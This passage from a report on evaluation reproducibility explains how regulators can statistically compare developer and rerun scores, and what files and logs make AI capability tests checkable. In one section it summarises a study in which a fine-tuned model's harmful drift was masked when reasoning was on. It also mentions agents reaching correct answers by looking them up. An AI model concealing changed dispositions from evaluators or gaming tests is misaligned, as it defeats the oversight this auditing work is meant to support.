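Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that only the tasks on which the runs disagree matter for deciding whether one score is really higher, so the 168 tasks with the same result in both runs don't count. If the model had the same chance of solving each task in both runs, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. In 24 of the 32 disagreements, the model solved the task only in the developer's run. With equal chances, that is as likely as getting 24 heads in 32 tosses of a fair coin.

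McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, turns this into a formula. With b tasks solved only by the developer's run and c solved only by the regulator's, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 8)² / 32 = 8

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. An exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives 0.007. Either way, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it looked insignificant in the totals.

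The first calculation, based on the totals, didn't detect the gap because it treated the runs as if each team had drawn its own tasks, and so allowed for one set being harder than the other. But both teams used the same set, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. In a related point, NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, and warns that the simple standard error is too large for the fixed set.

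Miller gives a standard error for paired results, which also works when a task can earn partial credit or has several attempts:

SE = √(variance of the per-task differences / n)

In the example, the difference is 1 on 24 tasks, −1 on 8 and 0 on the rest. The standard error is 2.8 points instead of 4.9, and the 90% interval runs from 3.4 to 12.6 points. The regulator can now be confident that the scores differ, but not that they differ by more than its 5-point margin.

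| Criterion | What the regulator needs | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference test on totals | Both scores and the number of tasks | p ≈ 0.10 | No significant difference |
| E_n score | Both scores and their uncertainties | 0.81 | Pass |
| Equivalence within 5 points, from totals | As for the difference test, plus a margin | About 0 to 16 points | Equivalence not shown |
| McNemar's test | Every task's result in both runs | p ≈ 0.005 | Real difference |
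| Equivalence within 5 points, task by task | Every task's result, plus a margin | 3.4 to 12.6 points | Equivalence not shown |

Nobody can work out the task-by-task result from the two scores, because many different patterns produce the same totals.

| Solved only by the developer's run | Solved only by the regulator's run | p-value from McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | Below 0.001 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.005 |
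| 40 | 24 | 0.046 |
| 57 | 41 | 0.11 |

The 32 disagreements are not suspicious in themselves, since sampling alone makes a model solve different tasks from one run to the next. When Kaplan ran an unmodified model twice on 40 difficult problems in mathematics and programming, the outcomes differed on 9, a higher rate of disagreement than in the example. However, three quarters of the 32 disagreements favour the developer, and this imbalance does need explaining.

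The developer has to store its results so that someone can match those for the same task. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the researchers kept the outcomes of 5,000 individual problems but did not link them across the conditions they were comparing. This ruled out a paired test, so their equivalence test relied on the averages of three runs. A stable identifier for each task would have prevented this.

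All these calculations assume that the 200 tasks are independent. If they were 40 problems in five versions each, a model that failed one version would often fail the other four. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. A regulator should therefore check for groups of related tasks before trusting a small p-value.

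### How many tasks are enough

Before starting a rerun, the regulator can calculate how many tasks it needs for a good chance of showing equivalence. If the true scores are the same, the number for an 80% chance is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × V / m²

Here m is the margin and V is the variance of the difference on a single task. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring a match to 5%. The 1.282 gives each of the two one-sided tests a 90% chance of passing, so both pass about 80% of the time.

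For two independent runs of a model that solves about 60% of tasks, V is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. A 5-point margin then requires about 1,640 tasks in each run, eight times as many as in the example. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.84 instead of 1.282, which would lower the requirement to about 1,190 tasks. But each one-sided test would then have only an 80% chance of passing, and both would pass only about 60% of the time.

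Pairing considerably reduces the number of tasks needed. When the runs use the same tasks and the true scores are equal, V is the share of tasks on which they disagree. At the example's rate of 16%, about 550 tasks would be enough. Singh found the same pattern when comparing compressed models (versions stored with fewer bits to make them cheaper to run) with their originals. For a typical comparison on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, pairing cut the requirement at a 2-point margin from 7,727 questions to 2,164. Halving the margin to 1 point quadrupled the requirement.

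A regulator usually can't add tasks to someone else's evaluation, but it can make more attempts at each task. If all the disagreement comes from chance, averaging K attempts per task in both the original and the rerun divides V by K. With three attempts per task, the example would need about 183 tasks, so the existing 200 would be enough.

The developer also has to attempt each task more than once, because a single attempt limits how precisely anyone can later check its score. With one attempt per task, chance in the developer's run would keep V at 0.08 or more, and the regulator would need at least 274 tasks, however many attempts it made itself.

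Pairing and repetition work best together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the smallest significant difference between two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. That difference was 11 points with one attempt per task and the runs treated as independent, 8 points with either pairing or averaging over repeated attempts, and 2 to 4 points with both. These figures are for detecting a difference between models, but the same reduction in noise helps a regulator show that two runs agree.

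### Whether the decision would be the same

A regulator may care less about the exact score than about whether a model needs stronger safeguards. It could then count the rerun as a match if both scores fall on the same side of the capability threshold.

| Threshold | Developer's 62% | Regulator's 54% | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Above | Above | Yes |
| 60% | Above | Below | No |

The rule is easy to explain and focuses on the consequences. It also allows large differences when the original score is far from the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, scores of 5% and 49% would match.

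The rule is too strict near the threshold. The disagreements in the example suggest that chance moves each run's score by about 2 points on these tasks. If the true score were 62%, two faithful runs would fall on opposite sides of 60% about 27% of the time, but almost never on opposite sides of 50%. Opposite results near the threshold are therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

Agreement at the 50% threshold is not entirely secure either. The regulator's 54% is about two standard errors above the threshold if the threshold refers to these 200 tasks. If it refers to a wider ability that the tasks represent, such as breaking into computer networks, the larger standard error of 3.5 points applies, and the true level could well be below 50%. A record should specify whether the threshold applies to the tasks themselves or to the wider ability.

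The Code uses a safety margin to account for some of this uncertainty. Its signatories must define measurable levels of risk and allow for problems such as under-elicitation when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 60% but strengthens safeguards once a score reaches 50%. Both scores in the example would then lead to the same action, though they wouldn't if the developer acted at 55%. The regulator should compare the scores with the level at which the developer would actually act, which may be lower than the published threshold.

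### Who should set the margin, and when

Whoever chooses the margin after seeing both scores can usually choose the verdict. In the example, a developer could say that agent tests are noisy and argue for 15 points, while a suspicious regulator could insist on 2. The regulator should set the margin, ask the developer for objections, and write down the final figure before starting the rerun. It will normally know the developer's score by then, but it won't know the rerun's score.

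Researchers who claim that two models perform equally well rarely state a numerical margin in advance or release results for the individual tasks behind the claim. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found neither in any of them.

The margin should depend mainly on the consequences of a wrong score. If an error of 5 points could not change the safeguards, the regulator has little reason to demand agreement within 2 points. A margin based only on how noisy the test is would have the same weakness as the E_n score, because a noisier test would get a wider margin. If the regulator can't afford enough runs for the margin it needs, it should report an inconclusive result.

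The regulator also has to consider how closely it can match the original setup. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points on agent leaderboards until the configurations are documented and matched. A regulator that set a 2-point margin and guessed the memory limits could fail an honest developer. If the record makes it possible, matching the machines would be better than widening the margin.

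The margin need not be the same in both directions. In a test of dangerous abilities, a regulator mainly worries that the developer's score is too low, so it could check only whether the rerun's true score is less than 5 points above the developer's. The example passes easily, since even the totals put the upper limit for the rerun's advantage at about 0.1 points. Singh's figure of 1,190 tasks would be right for this one-sided test. But passing doesn't rule out that the developer's score is too low, because the rerun team may have been less skilled and got less out of the model.

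For a test of safeguards, the dangerous direction is the opposite. If 62% and 54% were the shares of harmful requests the model refused, the regulator would worry about the shortfall. The task-by-task interval extends to a shortfall of 12.6 points, so the result would fail a one-sided 5-point limit.

The Code contains a one-sided rule of this kind for comparing two models. A developer can skip some requirements, including independent external evaluation, if a new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must all be lower than or equal to the old one's "within a negligible margin of error", which the Code does not quantify.

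The phrase could mean that the new model must not score significantly higher. On a 200-task benchmark, a test that uses only the models' total scores would then allow an increase of more than 9 points, and a smaller benchmark would allow even more. The phrase could instead mean that the true increase must be negligible. If negligible means less than 2 points and the models get different results on 16% of tasks, a developer would need about 2,470 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing this.

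The second reading fits the Code better, because the Code also requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainties such as measurement error. Measuring a difference imprecisely should not make it easier for a developer to get an exemption. The AI Office could settle the matter by publishing a margin for each type of benchmark.

### When matching scores are misleading

Two scores can agree because different errors cancel out. A regulator's better scaffold might add 6 points to its score while its tighter memory limit takes 6 away.

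McNemar's test detects disagreements that favour one side, so it would miss a difference in setup that helped on some tasks and hurt on about as many others. To check for one, the regulator can run its own setup twice and count the tasks whose results change. If its two runs disagree on 32 tasks but each disagrees with the developer's on 80, something other than sampling probably differs between the setups. The developer's run may have had a different tool or time limit.

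Results can also match even though the model itself has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it became more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. When up to three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

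A regulator that repeated such a test only with reasoning on could match the developer's score while running a different snapshot. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. The experiment used one small reasoning model and deliberate training, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with a frontier model.

Two teams that share a mistake, such as a faulty grader, may get closely matching results. The regulator therefore has to read some transcripts even when the numbers match, including those from a sample of tasks that both runs failed.

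### What to do after a mismatch

The easiest next step is to regrade the developer's stored outputs with the regulator's grader. If the score falls from 62% to about 54%, the teams probably grade differently.

If the grading agrees, the regulator can read the transcripts of the 24 tasks that only the developer's run solved. Several failures with the same error message would suggest a missing program or a time limit that was too short. The 8 tasks that only the regulator's run solved are also worth checking, since they may reveal a fault in the developer's setup.

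After correcting a suspected fault, the regulator should run all 200 tasks again and compare the result with its own earlier run. Changing one thing at a time shows which correction mattered. Retrying only the 24 tasks and adding any new successes to the score would be a mistake. If the model had an even chance at each, it would solve about 12 the second time by luck. The regulator's score would rise to 60%, and the mismatch would seem to disappear even though nothing had been fixed.

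More attempts may be needed to find out whether the gap exceeds the margin. If each side made three attempts per task and the averages stayed at 62% and 54%, the 90% interval would narrow to between 5.3 and 10.7 points. The whole interval would then be above the 5-point margin, so the regulator could call the mismatch material.

A regulator that checks many evaluations should expect some false alarms. If it reran 20 independent evaluations and every original score was sound, testing each at the 5% significance level would still produce at least one significant difference about 64% of the time. The regulator should use a stricter level for each test or repeat any rerun that differs significantly from the original before drawing conclusions about the developer.

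If a material difference remains after these checks and nobody can explain it, the regulator should publish both scores, the interval and the list of causes it has ruled out. Averaging the scores to 58% would be misleading, because the two runs evidently measured the model under different conditions.

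## What would have to accompany the written record

A regulator could prevent many unexplained mismatches by getting files from the developer along with the written record. The EU's Code of Practice mentions a secure release of data and code only as an example, so the regulator would have to ask for most of these files and would need to know which ones matter most.

### The contents of a rerunnable package

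The table ranks nine items by a rough judgement of how much each would help a regulator rerun an agent test such as the login task. For a multiple-choice test, the prompts and settings would move up to second place, because there is hardly any scaffold or machine to copy.

| | Item | What the regulator no longer has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preserved snapshot | Which version of the model produced the score |
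| 2 | Evaluation code | How the scaffold calls tools, shortens the history, retries errors and stops |
| 3 | Container images | The software, files and access on the test machine |
| 4 | Grader, with its version and rubric | How an output becomes a verdict |
| 5 | Prompts and settings as files | The exact wording, sampling settings, reasoning level and limits |
| 6 | Full transcripts | What the model received and did |
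| 7 | Time with the engineers | Choices that nobody wrote down |
| 8 | Results for each task | Which tasks counted, and whether chance explains a gap |
| 9 | Log of elicitation attempts, including failures | Which setups the developer tried and dropped |

The snapshot comes first because a rerun without it measures a different model.

An attempt to reproduce a published coding score suggests why the test code would also have to accompany the written record. The developers of OpenSWE-32B, an open coding model, had reported 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified but had not released their test code. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) matched the temperature, context window and step limit, used a scaffold configuration supplied by the developers, and reported 44.0% on a subset of 100 tasks. The subset may have been harder than the full set, but if it was chosen at random, chance would rarely produce a gap of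 18 points.

The other attempt succeeded because the researchers recovered the missing tools. OpenAI had published scores for its open model gpt-oss-20b without disclosing the tools or scaffold behind them. For *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026), the researchers prompted the model without defining any tools and noted which ones it tried to call anyway, presumably because of its training. With those tools and its native message format, the model scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, against OpenAI's 60.7%. This method would not reveal tools that a developer built only for a private test.

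A container image preserves the software environment as it was. Build instructions are a weaker substitute because running them a year later may install newer software. Even public tests need maintenance. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench changed 28 of its 89 tasks to correct mismatched resources, graders that didn't fit the instructions, and drift over time.

The grader's code and version determine how it judges an answer, but the regulator also needs to know how often the grader is wrong. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. A developer that follows this advice already has the sample and could include it.

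Prompts and settings rank only fifth because the code usually contains most of them. But testers can override the code's defaults when they start a run, so the regulator needs the prompts and settings used in the run that produced the score.

Transcripts show the combined result of these choices. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's instructions may come from a mix of the benchmark, the scaffold and the company serving the model, which makes them hard to reconstruct afterwards. They recommend that the log also include the grader's input, rubric and decision.

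Engineers can explain what the files leave unclear, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes staff interviews in the access that outside auditors should have. If the developer refuses to share its code, these interviews become second in value only to the snapshot. Raff's success in reproducing papers whose authors answered questions also suggests that such conversations help.

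The results for each task and the elicitation log help little in running the test but a great deal in interpreting it. Results for each task fit in a small file and allow a much more sensitive comparison than totals do, so a regulator should always ask for them. The elicitation log can expose selective reporting, and UK AISI has kept records of its failed experiments, which suggests that keeping such a log is practical.

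### Logs that a program can read

The testing program can collect much of this package automatically. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, writes a log file for every run. According to its *Log Files* documentation, one command extracts the run's configuration from the log, including the task, model, sampling settings and scaffold, and another repeats the run from that configuration. Repeating the run also requires the task's code and access to the model.

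UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the technical reference, lists the fields. The table shows what they would give a regulator.

| Part of the test | What the log contains | What the regulator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its name, its settings and any switch to a fallback model | A hash of the weights; details of the serving software |
| Code | The identifier of the saved version, and the versions of software packages | The code itself |
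| Machine | The type of isolated environment and its configuration | The container image |
| Limits | Tokens, time and number of messages | Usually nothing |
| Each attempt | The task, expected answer, messages, tool calls, errors and retries | Most of the raw requests to the model |
| Scoring | The graders' names and settings, and every score | The graders' code |

Some of these fields would answer questions that a written record often leaves open. One field in the log shows whether a token limit covers everything the model reads and writes or only what it writes. Another shows whether the code included changes that nobody had saved as a version. If it did, the identifier alone isn't enough to find the code that was run, and the regulator should ask for the changes.

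By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. A developer that expects a rerun should switch on full logging, since the raw requests are the best evidence of which settings reached the service.

Testers can correct a score after the run. If they use Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score, the author of the change and the reason for it. Someone who altered the file by other means might leave no record of the change, so a regulator could ask the developer to send a hash of each log as soon as the run ends. That still wouldn't reveal a run whose log the developer had deleted without sending a hash.

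An Inspect log can contain every question and expected answer, which makes it as sensitive as the test itself. But its header, which holds the configuration and overall scores, can be read separately. A developer could probably share the header even for a weapons-related test, after checking the settings for sensitive text.

Not every developer uses Inspect. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format, and programs can convert logs from Inspect and other frameworks into it. Each record has sections for the source of the result, the model, the settings and the scores, and an optional file holds individual outputs. The Evaluation Cards by Reuel and colleagues, which present such records to readers, are partly based on this format.

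The common format accepts incomplete records so that older results can be included. It makes missing settings visible but cannot recover any that nobody saved. Averaged across 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the temperature and only 27% name the service or program that ran the model.

Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on fourteen public benchmarks and compared each answer with the official one. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same recipe but used different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, a model's official answers were all empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real text. Someone comparing only the total scores might have blamed the model for either difference. The logs made the mismatches easy to find, but Batzner and colleagues caution that their format isn't always enough to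 identify the cause when details of the serving software are missing.

### Calibrating on a model with a known score

Even with a complete package, a regulator may make mistakes. It can check for them by first running its setup on a model whose score on the same test is already known. If the result falls below that score, at least part of any shortfall on the developer's model is probably due to the regulator's setup.

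The known score can come from an independent tester if the benchmark is public, but it has to come from the developer if the test is private. The developer could run the private test on an open model and include the result in the package. The regulator could then download that model's weights without depending on the developer for access.

Suppose the developer reports that an open model scores 60% on a private test of 400 tasks and that its new model scores 45%. The regulator gets 50% with the open model, 10 points below the developer's score. The table shows how this gap would change the interpretation of three possible scores for the new model.

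| Regulator's score for the new model | Difference from the developer's 45% | Difference after allowing for the shortfall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | −11 points | −1 point | The regulator's setup |
| 45% | 0 | +10 points | The developer may have understated the new model |
| 20% | −25 points | −15 points | An error by the developer, or a fault in the rerun that affects only the new model |

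The second row is the most useful, because without calibration the regulator would have reported a perfect match.

The adjustment is imprecise, however, because it combines four scores that each vary by chance. With one attempt per task and only totals to compare, the adjusted difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 10-point difference in the second row is barely statistically significant. Comparing results task by task would reduce the uncertainty.

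Subtracting the shortfall also assumes that it is the same for every model. If the developer had reported 6% for the new model, subtraction would predict a score of −4% for the regulator. The regulator could instead assume that it always gets five sixths of the developer's score, but that ratio may also differ between models. The open model should therefore resemble the new one as closely as possible. The adjusted figure is most useful for deciding what to investigate, and the regulator should find and repair the cause of the shortfall before relying on the new model's score.

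Calibration also can't expose an error that both teams share, such as a faulty grader.

The known score may itself be wrong. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks in their database had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. A regulator should therefore prefer a reference score that comes with transcripts.

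Testers already calibrate in this way on public benchmarks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a collection of more than 70 evaluations written for Inspect. Volunteers rebuild each test from its paper, run leading models on it and investigate any result that differs from the original by more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common because the original researchers often did not publish their exact settings.

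To save money, the volunteers often run only 10–20% of the tasks or spend at most $100. A run that small can expose a broken tool, but it can't confirm a score. If a model's true score is 50%, even a perfect copy of the test run on 20 tasks would produce a score within 5 points of that only about half the time.

Calibration on public tests can work well with a good scaffold. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a single scaffold with small adjustments for each model family reproduced the published scores, within confidence intervals, for 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. A regulator whose scaffold did as well could reasonably trust it on similar programming tasks, but would still have to show that it had rebuilt a private test correctly.

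### Objections to handing over the package

The package for a weapons test would be more dangerous than the written record if it leaked, since it may contain every question and answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of an auditing team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues add document rooms and escorts. For material too sensitive even for this, Brundage and colleagues propose AI-written summaries. A summary might help an auditor judge a test but isn't enough to rerun it, so a rerun would have to take place in a secure room.

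Leaked test questions are another worry. NIST avoids leaks in its AI Technology Evaluation programme by supplying blind test data itself, Defense One (2026) reports. The programme is voluntary and begins with image analysis in areas such as genomics and public safety. Supplying blind data protects the questions well, but it creates a new test, so it can't check a score the developer has already reported.

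A regulator could check the grading on a random sample of tasks. The developer could first send a hash of its full task list, which would prevent it from swapping in easier tasks after the draw. The regulator would then choose 40 of the 200 tasks at random and see only those. If the grader had misjudged 10 of the 200, the sample would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. But 40 tasks are too few to confirm the overall score, because an estimate from the sample would have a standard error of about 8 points at a true score of 50%.

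Trade secrets are a stronger objection to sharing code than to sharing results, because a developer may have spent months on a scaffold that it also uses in its products. Kirgis and colleagues recommend redaction and restricted access for transcripts, and the same approach could cover a scaffold. If a regulator only needs to know whether the scaffold produces the reported score, the developer could also keep the code and run it while the regulator observes.

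Cost is a good reason to be selective about which tests to rerun. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agent tests, repeated attempts and human grading. Keeping the files is much cheaper. Recent versions of Inspect, for example, shrink the logs of typical agent benchmarks to about a tenth of their former size. It would make sense for developers to save a package for every important test, and for regulators to rerun only those whose scores are close to a threshold or look suspicious.

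The most serious objection is that rules could keep poor methods in use. A regulator that prescribed today's scaffolds or graders might soon be enforcing outdated ones. The regulator can avoid much of this problem by asking for the files from whatever method the developer chose. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes a similar proposal for decisions that rest on judgement, such as OpenAI's choice to count refusals as successes. Developers would have to disclose each decision in a public classification maintained by the AI Office, but could still decide as they liked.

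A rule requiring developers to supply files could still influence how they test their models. A fixed set of questions is easy to package, but a week of attacks improvised by an expert is much harder to repeat. Developers might drop improvised testing to satisfy the rule, even though it may reveal more. A regulator should therefore accept transcripts and notes where a full package is impossible.

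### Reruns by the developer under observation

In an observed rerun, the developer's engineers repeat the test on their own machines while the regulator watches. This keeps the weights, code and questions on the developer's premises and removes most of the doubt about whether a low score is due to an inexperienced team.

The rerun needs safeguards to be worth more than a demonstration. The developer should first record hashes of the snapshot, code, containers and task list so that the regulator can detect any later changes. The regulator should choose the date and the tasks, add a few new tasks of its own, and decide in advance which failures justify a retry. During the run, the regulator can follow the log as the program writes it. Afterwards, it should keep a copy of the log, or at least a hash if the content is too sensitive to leave the building, and check a random selection of the grader's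 verdicts.

An observed rerun can show that the developer's setup produces roughly the reported score. Like any exact rerun, it is much less likely to reveal a fault in that setup or a capability the developer missed. The regulator will also learn little from watching unless it sends people who would notice an unusual setting.

There are some signs that developers may accept outsiders on their premises. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, and that Anthropic's chief executive has committed the company to hosting independent evaluators. Neither plan, as Lena describes it, specifies that the outsiders would watch a test being repeated, but people already working inside a company could do so with little extra effort.

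### When reading transcripts is better than a rerun

When a regulator has no particular doubt that the developer reported a score correctly but wants to know whether it reflects what the model can do, reading the transcripts is usually better than rerunning the test. A rerun would reproduce any fault in the test.

Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline tasks in τ-Bench, which test agents as customer service representatives. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had AI models check the transcripts, and then reviewed each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Some had ambiguous instructions, others had errors in the database or grading, and the remaining faulty tasks had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy.

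Across 13 models, agents solved an average of 20.8% of tasks in all five attempts, or 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded. Both figures amount to about 10 tasks, so agents almost never solved a faulty task in all five attempts. A perfect rerun of the original test would have reproduced the misleading 20.8%.

Transcripts can also show that an agent succeeded by looking up the answer, that the grader counted a refusal as inability, or that the agent took dangerous steps on the way to a correct result. Analysing them is manageable even for large tests. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI analysed 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely often yields more information than additional runs and costs less, though people have to check a sample of any labels that an AI model assigns.

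A rerun is still necessary if the regulator suspects the developer selected or altered the transcripts, or if it needs to know how the model performs under conditions the developer never tried.
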